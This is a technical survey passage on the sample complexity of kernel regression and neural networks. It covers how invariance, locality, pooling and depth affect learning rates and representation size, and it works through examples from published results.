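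Invariance does not change the exponent. For a Lipschitz target on the sphere, the error still falls only as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, and Bietti and colleagues showed that invariance alone cannot improve this rate or reduce the number of examples needed by more than a factor of $|G|$. With $d=1{,}000$, invariance to cyclic shifts is worth a thousand times as many examples, but $1{,}000^{2/1001}$ is about 1.014, so the error drops by little more than 1%. The gain is even smaller with few examples, because a larger share of low-degree patterns than of high-degree ones is invariant. Bietti and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed to approach the full factor $|G|$ can grow exponentially with $d$.

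Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, studied smaller training sets, in which $n$ grows as a power of $d$. If the target is a polynomial of degree $\ell$ that is invariant to cyclic shifts, the averaged kernel needs about $d^{\ell-1}$ examples, compared with about $d^{\ell}$ for the ordinary kernel.

That factor happens to equal the number of shifts, but the size of the group is not a reliable measure of the saving in this regime. Mei and colleagues give the example of finely sampled signals with only $d$ nonzero Fourier coefficients. These signals can be shifted by any distance, so the group is infinite, but the saving is still a factor of $d$.

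They also compared two common ways of using a symmetry without changing the kernel. Data augmentation, which adds every transformed copy of each example to the training set, is equivalent to using the averaged kernel when the group is finite. Averaging an ordinary kernel's predictions over the group after training does not significantly improve them. With too few examples, the ordinary kernel fails to learn the high-degree part of the target, so that part is also missing from the averaged predictions.

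For patches, the same counting explains the parallel curves. When patches do not overlap, a convolutional kernel merges the local kernel's $|P|$ copies of each wave, one per patch, into a single eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. On a shift-invariant target, the local learner's error therefore behaves as

$$\varepsilon(n)\sim\left(\frac{n}{|P|}\right)^{-\beta},$$

with $\beta=\alpha/q$ as before. It has to learn the same function again in every position. Favero and colleagues confirmed the factor $|P|$ in simulations.

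Reducing the number of examples needed by a given factor lowers the error more when the error decays with a larger exponent. With a thousand overlapping patches of size $q=3$ and $\alpha=1$, the thousandfold saving in examples reduces the error tenfold at every $n$. Without locality, the same saving reduces the error by about 1%.

### Continuous symmetries can remove dimensions

The exponent can change if the symmetries form a continuous family, such as rotations. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, found the minimax rate for invariant functions with $r$ square-integrable derivatives on a smooth, bounded space $M$. Up to constants it is

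$$\left(\frac{v\,\mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{2r/(2r+d')},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the noise. The quotient space $M/G$ treats all symmetric copies of an input as a single point, and $d'$ is its dimension. An invariant function is really a function on this smaller space, and the number of invariant waves with frequency up to $R$ grows as $\mathrm{vol}(M/G)\,R^{d'}$.

A finite group divides the volume by $|G|$ and leaves the dimension unchanged, which gives the factor found above. A continuous group can reduce the dimension by as much as its own dimension. Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider a cloud of $m$ points in three-dimensional space whose label stays the same when the cloud is moved or rotated, or when its points are reordered. Invariance to translation and rotation, which have three dimensions each, reduces the dimension from $3m$ to $3m-6$, and invariance to reordering multiplies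 the effective number of examples by $m!$.

The gain is large for three points, because the nine coordinates reduce to the three side lengths of a triangle. The exponent then rises from 0.31 to 0.57 when $r=2$. For a hundred points, the dimension falls only from 300 to 294.

A large enough symmetry can remove the curse completely. A function on the sphere that is unchanged by every rotation about a known axis depends only on latitude, so $d'=1$ whatever $d$ is. Shifts of an image form a far smaller family, with only two dimensions even if we treat them as continuous. Removing two dimensions from several thousand barely changes the exponent.

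### Locality and pooling together

In a very wide network in the lazy regime, sharing filters brings no gain unless the network also pools. Suppose a network uses the same filters everywhere but gives each position its own output weights. In its neural tangent kernel, each comparison of patches at two different positions is multiplied by two independent random output weights, whose product averages to zero. Only comparisons at the same position remain, which gives the kernel of a locally connected network. Pooling gives all positions the same output weights, so the comparisons between different positions stay in the kernel.

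Pooling can also be partial, in which case the same patch content, such as a vertical edge, can contribute differently to the output at different positions in the input. Bietti showed that the norm of a one-layer convolutional kernel penalises rapid changes in this contribution across positions, and that wider pooling increases the penalty. Global pooling, the extreme case, forces the contribution to be the same everywhere.

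Misiakiewicz and Mei measured the separate and joint effects on one kind of target, a degree-$\ell$ polynomial that applies the same function to every patch of $q$ adjacent inputs and adds the results. Their table gives the number of examples each kernel needs, up to constants. Local pooling averages over $\omega$ adjacent positions, and the numerical column uses $d=1{,}000$, $q=10$, $\ell=3$ and $\omega=10$.

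| Kernel | Examples needed | Worked value | Growth with $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $d^{\ell}$ | 1,000,000,000 | power rises with $\ell$ |
| Global pooling only | $d^{\ell-1}$ | 1,000,000 | power rises with $\ell$ |
| Locality only | $dq^{\ell-1}$ | 100,000 | proportional |
| Locality, pooling over $\omega$ positions | $dq^{\ell-1}/\omega$ | 10,000 | proportional |
| Locality and global pooling | $q^{\ell-1}$ | 100 | none |

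We can recover the entries by counting. For inputs of $\pm1$, the eigenfunctions of the fully connected kernel are products of distinct inputs, and about $d^{\ell}$ of them have $\ell$ factors, ignoring constants. If all the factors must fit in one patch, there are $d$ choices for the first factor and about $q^{\ell-1}$ for the rest. Global pooling merges the $d$ shifted copies of each product into one pattern, which removes a factor of $d$ with or without locality. Local pooling favours the roughly $d/\omega$ combinations of shifted copies that vary slowly with position.

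The entries correspond to different senses of defeating the curse. Most targets are not exact polynomials, so a smaller error requires a higher degree $\ell$. In the first two rows, a higher degree also raises the power of $d$. Those entries are polynomial in $d$ at any fixed degree, but no single power of $d$ is large enough for every accuracy, so these kernels do not achieve polynomial tractability. With locality, the entry is proportional to $d$ at every degree, which achieves polynomial tractability if $q$ stays fixed. Adding global pooling removes the dependence on $d$, which defeats the curse in the strongest of the three senses.

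A separate theorem for fixed $d$ and $q$ supports this reading. Misiakiewicz and Mei showed that pooling replaces the $d$ in their error bound for local kernels, $C(d/n)^{\theta}$, with an effective dimension. This dimension is 1 under global pooling and at most $d/\omega^{1/a}$ under local pooling, where the eigenvalues of the single-patch kernel fall as $m^{-a}$ with $a>1$. The guaranteed reduction from local pooling is therefore by a factor somewhat less than $\omega$. Pooling doesn't change the exponent $\theta$, which without locality is still of order $1/d$ for Lipschitz targets, so global pooling alone does not defeat the curse even in the weakest sense.

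For cubic targets, locality saves more examples than pooling only when $d$ exceeds $q^2$. The earlier simulations of Misiakiewicz and Mei used $d=30$ and $q=10$, so pooling saves more there. The predicted requirement was about 900 examples for global pooling alone and 3,000 for locality alone. It was about 600 for locality with pooling over five positions and 100 for locality with global pooling. The measured errors dropped near these sample sizes.

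A second target in the same simulations shows the risk of pooling. It was the same sum of products of three neighbours, but with signs that alternated from one position to the next. The fully connected and purely local kernels learned it as easily as the first target. Pooling over five positions multiplies the eigenvalue of the constant-sign pattern by 5 and that of the alternating pattern by 0.2, and the kernel with this pooling did worse on the alternating target. Both kernels with global pooling failed to learn it at all, because it is uncorrelated with every shift-invariant function.

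The assumptions behind the table are strong. The inputs are uniform on the hypercube, so neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated, unlike those in photographs. Misiakiewicz and Mei chose this distribution because it gives the eigenfunctions an exact form. The kernels have only one layer, and patches cover at most half the input. The proof for local pooling also uses a simplified kernel whose pooling regions do not overlap, though Misiakiewicz and Mei expect the result to hold without this simplification.

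### Trained networks

A wide fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. Any proof that the fully connected architecture needs more examples must therefore assume something about the training algorithm.

Upper bounds are not enough either. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) examined a popular type of bound that depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. It gave convolutional and locally connected networks the same guarantee up to logarithmic factors, and it missed the benefit of translation symmetry. When they replaced half of a set of CIFAR-10 images with shifted copies of the other half, the gap between a convolutional network's training and test error shrank at equal values of the complexity measure.

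Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, obtained a true separation from a symmetry of the training algorithm. If a fully connected network starts from Gaussian weights and trains by gradient descent, rotating every training and test input in the same way does not change the distribution of its predictions, because the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Training therefore treats the directions that correspond to individual pixels like any others, and the network can learn a target only if it can learn every rotated version of that target equally well.

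Their task has independent Gaussian inputs and the label

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i\le d/2}x_i^2-\sum_{i>d/2}x_i^2\Big).$$

Rotation does not change the distribution of the inputs, so the correct rotated version cannot be identified from the inputs alone. The rotated versions include a family with about $d^2/8$ free parameters. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the network needs at least a constant times $d^2$ examples, however deep or wide it is. A two-layer convolutional network that pools over each half of the input needs a number of examples that does not depend on $d$. In experiments with images of 3,072 numbers, where the label recorded which of two colour channels had the larger norm, convolutional networks consistently did better on both Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 images.

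This argument does not apply to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which gives the pixel directions a special role. But Adam still ignores the order of the pixels. For algorithms that do so, Li and colleagues studied the task of telling whether two white pixels in a black image are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter, while a convolutional network can, with 99% probability, classify every image correctly after about nine examples.

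These gaps are polynomial in $d$. They show that the architecture matters, but a lower bound of $d^2$ examples is far below the exponential number needed to learn an arbitrary function.

*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) found a larger gap, in computing time. The target is any function of $t$ consecutive bits at one unknown position, with $t$ about $\log d$. A convolutional network with enough random filters has some that respond to each of the $2^t$ possible patterns. The output weights then only have to pick out the right position and assign each pattern its value. Since $2^t$ is polynomial in $d$, gradient descent finds this solution in polynomial time.

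For the fully connected network, the target is the product of the $t$ consecutive bits. The initial weights treat all inputs alike, so nothing at the start of training favors consecutive bits over any other group of $t$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $t=10$ there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ groups, and their products are all uncorrelated. The expected squared gradient at the start is therefore on the order of the network's size divided by the number of groups. Unless the network is larger than any polynomial in $d$, training stalls immediately.

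Picking out one function among all those that depend on ten of a thousand bits takes about 1,100 bits of information, so an exhaustive search would need only several thousand examples to reach 10% error. A shortage of data is therefore not the obstacle here. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that the argument relies on the gradient being too small for a computer of finite precision to resolve, and gives no lower bound on the number of examples.

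Weight sharing adds nothing to Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's result. Their proof does not use it, and a locally connected network does equally well, as one would expect when the relevant bits are always in the same place.

Lahoti and colleagues study a task in which the position of the relevant patch varies. Each input consists of $|P|=d/q$ separate patches. One patch, chosen at random for each example, contains an unknown signal vector multiplied by the label $\pm1$, and Gaussian noise of variance $v$ covers the whole input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a fixed small error requires the following numbers of examples.

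| Network | Examples needed | $d=1{,}000$, $q=10$, $v=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $v\,d^2/q$ | 100,000 |
| Locally connected | at least $v\,d$; at most $v\,\lvert P\rvert(\lvert P\rvert+q)$ | 1,000 to 11,000 |
| Convolutional | at most $v(\lvert P\rvert+q)$ | 110 |

The lower bounds apply to every training algorithm with the appropriate rotational symmetry. In their proof, a network without weight sharing must learn the signal separately in each position, from only $n/|P|$ examples. For each position, a locally connected network must estimate a vector of $q$ numbers from noisy data, which takes about $vq$ examples. A fully connected network is not given the patch locations, so each estimate involves about $d$ numbers and takes about $vd$ examples. A convolutional network uses all $n$ examples to estimate one vector of $q$ numbers.

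The upper bounds come from two steps of gradient descent. The first step makes the filters weakly resemble the signal. A threshold in the activation function then screens out patches that contain only noise, and the second step recovers the signal from the remaining patches. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra $|P|$ in $|P|+q$ comes from this procedure. This extra term weakens the separation they can prove. In the worked example, they can guarantee only that the convolutional network has at least about a ninefold advantage over the locally connected one, although the heuristic count suggests a factor of $|P|=100$.

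Weight sharing seems much more important in the moving-signal task than in the kernel results, where locality alone determined the exponent. Yet the saving expected from sharing is the same factor, $|P|$, in both. The kernel results concern arbitrary functions on each patch, so a fully connected kernel suffers from the full curse of dimensionality, and a factor of $|P|$ is small compared with the exponential saving from locality. The moving-signal task requires finding only a single vector, so the lower bound for the fully connected network is polynomial, and locality and weight sharing each account for one factor of $|P|$ in the count. Favero and colleagues also compared exponents at fixed $d$, which hides any constant factor, whereas Lahoti and colleagues fixed the error and varied the number of patches.

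### Short filters and expressivity

*On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) bounds the gap between test and training error for every network whose weights have limited norms. For average pooling and a standard class of activation functions, including ReLU, the bound is proportional to the product of the norms of the filters and output weights, divided by $\sqrt n$. It does not depend on the input dimension, the number of filters or the size of the symmetry group. Some forms of weight sharing that do not respect the symmetry have a similar bound, so reusing weights can limit overfitting even if the pattern of reuse does not match a symmetry of the data, though such a network may fit the target less well.

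Restricting the filters to small patches tightens the bound further but limits what the network can express. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter that occupies few positions must spread over many frequencies. A filter on a single pixel, for example, responds equally to all of them. If the inputs contain only a narrow band of frequencies, only a long filter can concentrate on that band. The best patch size therefore depends on the frequencies in the data as well as the size of the target's pieces.

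## What depth adds when the kernel is fixed

A one-layer convolutional kernel can represent only sums of functions of single patches. A network with more layers is still a fixed kernel in the lazy regime. The extra layers change almost nothing in a fully connected network, but in a convolutional network they produce a kernel that can represent interactions across the whole input and still learns local functions at nearly the same rate as a kernel built for them.

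### Fully connected layers

For inputs of unit length, the kernel of a wide fully connected network depends only on $c = x\cdot x'$, the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Each extra ReLU layer with random weights applies the same function to the result of the layer below:

$$\kappa_1(c)=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big(c\,(\pi-\arccos c)+\sqrt{1-c^2}\Big).$$

When two inputs nearly coincide, $c=1-u$ for some small $u$, and

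$$\kappa_1(1-u)=1-u+a\,u^{3/2}+\dots,\qquad a=\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}.$$

Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, proved that the first fractional power of $u$ in such an expansion determines how fast the eigenvalues fall. If that power is $\nu$, the eigenvalues of patterns with frequency $k$ fall as $k^{-(d-1)-2\nu}$. Applying $\kappa_1$ twice gives

$$\kappa_1\big(\kappa_1(1-u)\big)=1-u+2a\,u^{3/2}+\dots$$

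The coefficient doubles, but the power stays at $3/2$ however many layers are added. For the neural tangent kernel, the power is $1/2$ at every depth. Deep and shallow kernels therefore have the same eigenvalue decay up to a constant. A minor exception is that with one hidden layer and no bias terms, either the odd or the even high frequencies have zero eigenvalues. *A Spectral Analysis of Dot-product Kernels* (2020) sorts kernels of this type by whether their eigenvalues decay polynomially, geometrically or faster, and places deep ReLU networks in the polynomial group.

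In experiments, adding layers barely changed the neural tangent kernel's accuracy. After training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, it classified 98.49% of test images correctly with one hidden layer and 98.46% with four. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 90.65% and 90.50%.

Depth does change the decay if each unit outputs 0 or 1 according to the sign of its input. The corresponding expansion starts with $u^{1/2}$, and each further layer halves the power, to $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on. The eigenvalues then fall a little more slowly, but their exponent still depends on $d$. These units are also hard to train, because their output has zero slope almost everywhere.

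### The tree of receptive fields

*What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2023) carries out the corresponding analysis for deep convolutional networks. The networks have non-overlapping patches and no pooling, so their connections form a tree. A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs that can affect it. For example, if there are 12 inputs, each first-layer filter covers 3 of them, and each of the next two layers joins units in pairs, then the receptive fields in the three hidden layers contain 3, 6 and 12 inputs.

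The kernel has the same tree structure. It first compares $x$ and $x'$ patch by patch. Each higher node then averages the comparisons below it and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

The simplest case has two inputs per patch, scaled so that each patch is a point on a circle. One angle then describes each patch, and there are $p=d/2$ angles in all. Let $\theta_i$ be the difference between the angles of $x$ and $x'$ in patch $i$. With two hidden layers, the second of which joins all the patches, the neural tangent kernel of nearby inputs is approximately

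$$K\approx 3-A\sum_i|\theta_i|-B\Big(\sum_i\theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive and depend on $p$.

Each hidden layer adds a kink to the kernel, the first in each angle separately and the second in the overall distance. These kinks control the eigenvalues at high frequencies, because the smooth part of the kernel contributes very little there. The term $|\theta_i|$ contributes only to waves that vary in patch $i$ alone, with eigenvalues that fall as $k^{-2}$. The term in the overall distance contributes to waves that span several patches, with eigenvalues that fall as $k^{-(p+1)}$. In a fully connected network, every layer adds a kink in the overall distance, so the terms merge into one with a larger coefficient.

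For any number of layers, Cagnetta and colleagues proved that the eigenfunctions divide into sectors, one for each hidden layer. To find an eigenfunction's sector, take the smallest receptive field that contains every variable it depends on. If this field has $t$ dimensions, the eigenvalue falls as

$$k^{-(2\nu+t)},$$

where $\nu=1/2$ for the neural tangent kernel and $\nu=3/2$ if only the output weights are trained. Scaling a patch to unit length removes one dimension, so a patch of three inputs counts as two dimensions. A fully connected kernel on the same $p$ dimensions gives every wave of frequency $k$ an eigenvalue of order $k^{-(2\nu+p)}$, even if the wave depends on a single patch.

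For example, with $p=8$ and $\nu=1/2$, a wave of frequency 10 in one angle has an eigenvalue of about $10^{-2}$ in the convolutional kernel and $10^{-9}$ in the fully connected one, ignoring constants. Distance here means distance along the tree. If two neighbouring patches are on opposite sides of the tree's top division, the only receptive field that contains both is the whole input, so a wave that involves both belongs to the last sector.

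### A rate set by the target

If the top receptive field covers the whole input, the deep kernel can approximate any function, so it avoids the error floor that a one-layer kernel reaches when its patches are too small. Because of the order of its eigenvalues, it also learns some targets faster than a fully connected kernel does.

The rule that $n$ examples suffice for the $n$ leading patterns gives the rate. Most waves span the whole input, so the last sector determines how the eigenvalues fall with rank: the $n$-th is about $n^{-(1+2\nu/p)}$, or nearly $1/n$ when $p$ is large. Waves within a field of $t$ dimensions have eigenvalues above $1/n$ up to a frequency of about $n^{1/(2\nu+t)}$. If the target depends only on that field and has $r$ derivatives, the squared error left beyond frequency $k$ is about $k^{-2r}$. Without noise or a ridge, the exponent is therefore

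$$\beta\approx\frac{2r}{2\nu+t},$$

which does not contain $p$.

This argument relies on the heuristic ridgeless rule. For noisy labels and a suitably chosen ridge, Cagnetta and colleagues obtained a rigorous bound. For two-input patches, the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-\beta}$ with

$$\beta=\frac{2r(2\nu+p)}{2r(2\nu+p)+(2\nu+t)\,p}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2r}{2r+2\nu+t}\quad\text{as } p\to\infty.$$

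The corresponding exponent for a fully connected kernel is $2r/(2r+p)$. With $r=2$, $\nu=1/2$, $t=3$ and $p=500$, the exponent is 0.5 for the deep convolutional kernel and about 0.008 for the fully connected one. Halving the error takes 4 times as many examples with the convolutional kernel and about $10^{38}$ times as many with the fully connected one.

A method designed for this three-dimensional field alone could reach Stone's exponent, $2r/(2r+t)=0.57$. The deep kernel's exponent is slightly lower because it uses part of its capacity on waves the target does not contain. With a million noise-free examples, ignoring constants, it learns local frequencies up to about 32, while a kernel restricted to the field would learn them up to 100. But the deep kernel doesn't require knowing the target's scale in advance, as choosing the best patch size for a one-layer kernel would.

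The bound also holds for sums of local functions at different positions. However, its constant may depend on the kernel and hence on $d$, so the result defeats the curse only in the weakest sense, in that the exponent does not depend on $d$.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the ridgeless prediction with deep kernels as both teacher and student, using 128 to 8,192 training examples and averaging over 16 runs. One student with three hidden layers learned targets from teachers with one, two and three hidden layers. The measured curves closely followed the predicted exponents. Only the target from the deepest teacher, which depended on the whole input, showed the curse of dimensionality, because the exponent for such global targets shrank as the number of variables grew. The predictions also held for overlapping patches and for inputs drawn from a cube or a Gaussian distribution. In separating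 two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, deep convolutional kernels did best, and shallow kernels, both convolutional and fully connected, did worst.

### When the dimension grows with the data

The eigenvalue formula for sectors describes high frequencies at a fixed dimension. With thousands of input dimensions, a realistic training set may be too small to learn those frequencies. Xiao (2021), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, studied which polynomials a deep kernel can learn in this situation, letting the sample size $n$ grow as a power of the dimension $d$, $n\sim d^{\rho}$.

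Filter sizes also grow as powers of $d$ in this limit. Each polynomial eigenfunction has a learning index $r$, and its eigenvalue is of order $d^{-r}$. Xiao proved that with $d^{\rho}$ examples, the kernel learns every eigenfunction with an index below $\rho$ and none with an index above it.

The index is the sum of two parts. The first is the polynomial's degree weighted by patch size, so with patches of $d^{1/4}$ inputs, each degree adds $1/4$. The second measures how far apart the relevant patches are. It is the total length of the shortest set of branches that joins them to the output, where a branch into a node with $d^{1/4}$ children has length $1/4$.

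For example, if $d=256$ and each of four convolutional layers has filters of size $4=d^{1/4}$, the path from one patch to the output has length $3/4$. A product of two variables in the same patch has index $3/4+2/4=5/4$. If the variables are in patches that meet only at the top of the tree, the two paths do not overlap and the index is $6/4+2/4=2$. The table gives the number of examples corresponding to such indices, ignoring constants.

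| Target | Fully connected | One convolutional layer | Four convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two variables, same patch | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Product of two variables, distant patches | 65,536 | impossible | 65,536 |
| Degree-5 polynomial, one patch | $10^{12}$ | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Product of three variables, distant patches | 17 million | impossible | 17 million |

The deep kernel matches the better of the other two in every row. It has no advantage over the fully connected kernel when every factor lies in a different, distant patch, because a product of $\ell$ such factors still takes about $d^{\ell}$ examples to learn. With depth, a single kernel can therefore learn both complicated local functions and simple long-range ones from a feasible number of examples, but not functions that are both complicated and long-range.

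Xiao tested the theory at $d=256$ with 327,680 examples, or about $d^{2.28}$, and a target that was a sum of eight eigenfunctions. The fully connected kernel and network learned the parts of degree one and two but not those of degree three or higher. The four-layer convolutional kernel learned the parts roughly in order of their index. It made good progress on a degree-5 polynomial with index 2, while the other architectures made none. A finite-width network trained by gradient descent learned this polynomial completely, but it was unexpectedly slow to learn a product of two distant variables, also with index 2. Xiao suspected that the slowness came from an effect of gradient descent that the kernel theory leaves out.

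### Interactions between patches in photographs

Bietti provides evidence from CIFAR-10 on how much these interactions matter for real images. He kept the first layer of a two-layer convolutional kernel fixed and varied the second, which determines how many patches can interact.

| Second layer | Interactions between patches | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 80.9% |
| Quadratic | pairs | 86.9% |
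| Cubic | up to triples | 87.7% |
| Exponential | any number | 87.9% |

Interactions between pairs of patches account for six of the seven percentage points gained. With larger patches in the second layer, a polynomial of degree four reached 88.3%, about the same as an earlier kernel with ten layers. Good accuracy on these photographs thus requires some interaction between patches, but apparently only among a few at a time.

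The second layer's patch size limits how far apart two interacting patches can be. Pooling after the first layer favours joint contributions that change slowly with the distance between the patches, and pooling after the second favours those that change slowly as the pair moves across the image.

Bietti also derived error bounds for a target that applies one function $g$ to every pair of patches and adds the results. With $|P|$ positions and no pooling, the bound is proportional to $|P|^{2.5}/\sqrt n$. With global pooling after the first layer and a second-layer patch of a single position, it is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, provided that different patches are uncorrelated in a suitable sense. This reduces the number of examples that guarantees a given error by a factor of $|P|^5$, although these are upper bounds and the true reduction may be smaller. The function $g$ must have a finite norm,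 which is a much milder condition for a function of two small patches than for a function of the whole image.

The evidence on pooling is mixed. Cagnetta and colleagues consider it inessential to their conclusions. A small convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 without pooling or overlapping patches reached 53% accuracy, compared with 62% for the standard version. With 10,000 training images, Bietti's kernels reached less than 40% accuracy when simple subsampling replaced pooling, while comparable kernels with pooling reached about 80%. A theory without pooling therefore leaves out much of what makes fixed kernels work on photographs.

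Bietti's kernels are also smooth, so the kinks that create separate decay rates at high frequencies cannot explain their accuracy. Xiao's analysis does not depend on kinks, and his experiments also used smooth kernels, so his analysis is the more natural explanation of why a second layer helps here. However, it assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed, and real photographs are not.

### Why random deep networks are hard to learn

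Since a deep convolutional kernel has a hierarchical structure, one might expect it to learn hierarchical targets easily. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this idea on the most obvious example, the output of a deep convolutional network with random weights and infinite width. If its top receptive field covers the whole input, no method can learn this target with an error that falls faster than

$$n^{-3/p}.$$

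For $p=100$, halving the error takes about ten billion times as many examples, even when the student has the same architecture as the teacher.

The proof uses the fact that the output of such a network is a Gaussian random function whose correlations are given by the network's own kernel with $\nu=3/2$. When the distribution of targets is known, no method has a smaller average squared error than Bayesian inference with that distribution. For noise-free labels, the Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridgeless regression with the matching kernel, so it is enough to find the error of that method.

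The target's average squared coefficients equal the kernel's eigenvalues, which fall with rank as $m^{-(1+3/p)}$. The part beyond the first $n$ patterns is therefore

$$\sum_{m>n}m^{-(1+3/p)}\sim n^{-3/p}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues took this rate from the heuristic ridgeless rule. But the lemma requires only a lower bound, and the tail sum is a proven lower bound when the kernel matches the target's correlations. The result is an average over random targets, so it does not depend on a few unusually difficult ones.

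A Gaussian random function with the same smoothness but no hierarchy gives the same exponent. The tree restricts which inputs meet at each node but not how much information passes through the node. Each node stands for an infinitely wide layer, so it can pass on a complete description of its receptive field. If every input takes ten values, a node above two inputs can distinguish all 100 combinations, and the top node of a tree with 16 inputs can distinguish all $10^{16}$. The output can then depend on all these combinations in a complicated way.

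Nesting scalar functions is a much stronger restriction. In

$$f^*(x)=g\big(h_1(x_{\text{left}}),\,h_2(x_{\text{right}})\big),$$

each half of the input affects the output through a single number. Two left halves with the same value of $h_1$ are interchangeable, whatever the right half contains. If $h_1$ takes only ten values, it sorts all possible left halves into ten groups, and $g$ needs to know only the group. Repeating this at every node is what reduced the table of $10^{16}$ entries to 1,500 in the earlier count for a binary tree.

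Schmidt-Hieber's rates imply that the examples contain enough information to learn such functions efficiently. A fixed kernel may still fail to do so, because it ranks its patterns without using the labels and so cannot single out those that depend on the unknown $h_1$ and $h_2$. Consistent with this, Cagnetta and colleagues mention preliminary results in which their deep convolutional kernels did not appear to learn the target efficiently when $g$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ were random Gaussian functions.

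## How deep networks represent nested functions with few parameters

A binary tree of two-variable functions can be stored in $d-1$ small tables, whereas an arbitrary function of $d$ variables needs one enormous table. Similarly, to approximate a smooth function with this tree structure, a network with one hidden layer may need exponentially many units in $d$, but a deep network connected like the tree needs a number roughly proportional to $d$. These results concern only representation, not how many examples it takes to learn the function or whether training succeeds.

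### The theorem for binary trees

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, compared shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, with deep networks shaped like a binary tree. Each node of the tree is itself a small shallow network with two inputs and one output. The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between network and target anywhere on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. Ignoring constants, the numbers of units that guarantee this error are

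$$N_{\text{shallow}}\sim\varepsilon^{-d/r},\qquad N_{\text{tree}}\sim(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}.$$

The first holds for every target with $r$ bounded derivatives, and the second for every binary tree of two-variable functions that each have $r$ bounded derivatives.

The shallow count relies on the fact that smooth units can imitate polynomials. For small $h$,

$$\sigma(b+hx)+\sigma(b-hx)-2\sigma(b)\approx h^2\sigma''(b)\,x^2,$$

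so two units and a constant, scaled up by $1/h^2$, produce $x^2$. About $k^d$ units are enough for all polynomials of degree $k$ in $d$ variables. Such polynomials approximate a function with $r$ derivatives to within about $k^{-r}$, and setting $k^{-r}=\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ units. The nonlinearity must be smooth and not itself a polynomial. ReLU has a kink, but Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give matching counts for ReLU networks and Lipschitz functions.

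For the tree, we apply the shallow result to each node with $d=2$. About $\delta^{-2/r}$ units approximate a node to within $\delta$. Suppose a node should apply $h$ to the pair of inputs $u$. In the network, an approximation $P$ of $h$ instead receives a slightly wrong pair $u'$ from the nodes below. The error at the node's output satisfies

$$|h(u)-P(u')|\le|h(u)-h(u')|+|h(u')-P(u')|.$$

The second term is at most $\delta$. If the output of $h$ changes by at most $K$ times the larger change in its inputs, the first term is at most $K$ times the error from the level below. Adding up $L$ levels gives a total error of at most

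$$\delta\,(1+K+\dots+K^{L-1})\le L\,K^{L-1}\,\delta\qquad(K\ge1).$$

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) states the last bound for compositions in general. Mhaskar and colleagues limit the derivatives of each piece so that $K\le1$, which keeps the total error to at most $\delta\log_2 d$.

With $d=8$, $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the shallow network needs $0.01^{-4}$, or 100 million, units. The tree has seven nodes of $0.01^{-1}=100$ units each, or 700 in total. Making each node three times as accurate, to allow for errors adding up over three levels, raises the total to 2,100. With 16 inputs, the shallow network needs $10^{16}$ units, while the tree needs 6,000, with each node four times as accurate to allow for its four levels.

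The limit on $K$ matters more as the number of levels grows. A binary tree with 1,024 inputs has ten levels, so with $K=2$ the bound allows node errors to grow 5,120-fold. More accurate nodes can offset this with a moderate increase in parameters. For a chain of 1,000 nested functions with $K=2$, the bound on error growth exceeds $10^{300}$. The theorem therefore guarantees small networks for nested functions only if there are few levels or the component functions do not amplify errors.

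Poggio and colleagues extend the unit count to any graph without loops. A node $v$ with $t_v$ inputs and $r_v$ derivatives contributes about $\varepsilon^{-t_v/r_v}$ units, so a rough function, meaning one with few derivatives, needs few units if it has few inputs. In their example, a general Lipschitz function of two variables takes about 10,000 units at $\varepsilon=0.01$, but $|x_1^2-x_2^2|$ takes only about 100 because its only rough part, the absolute value, has a single input.

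The theorem does not require weight sharing, because the exponential saving comes from the small number of inputs per node. If all nodes on a level compute the same function, sharing weights reduces the number of different nodes from $d-1$ to $\log_2 d$, or from seven to three when $d=8$.

### Networks that contain the tree

Poggio and colleagues note that the network only has to contain the target's graph, not match it exactly, because the extra connections can have zero weights. A fully connected network with enough layers and units contains every binary tree, whichever inputs the tree pairs together.

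However, the larger network has more parameters to fit. In the example with $d=8$ and 100 units per node, the three levels have 400, 200 and 100 units. The tree has four parameters per unit, or 2,800 in total. A fully connected network with the same layers has about 104,000, or 37 times as many, though still far fewer than the shallow network. Poggio and colleagues suggest that a learning method favouring sparse weights might partly avoid this problem.

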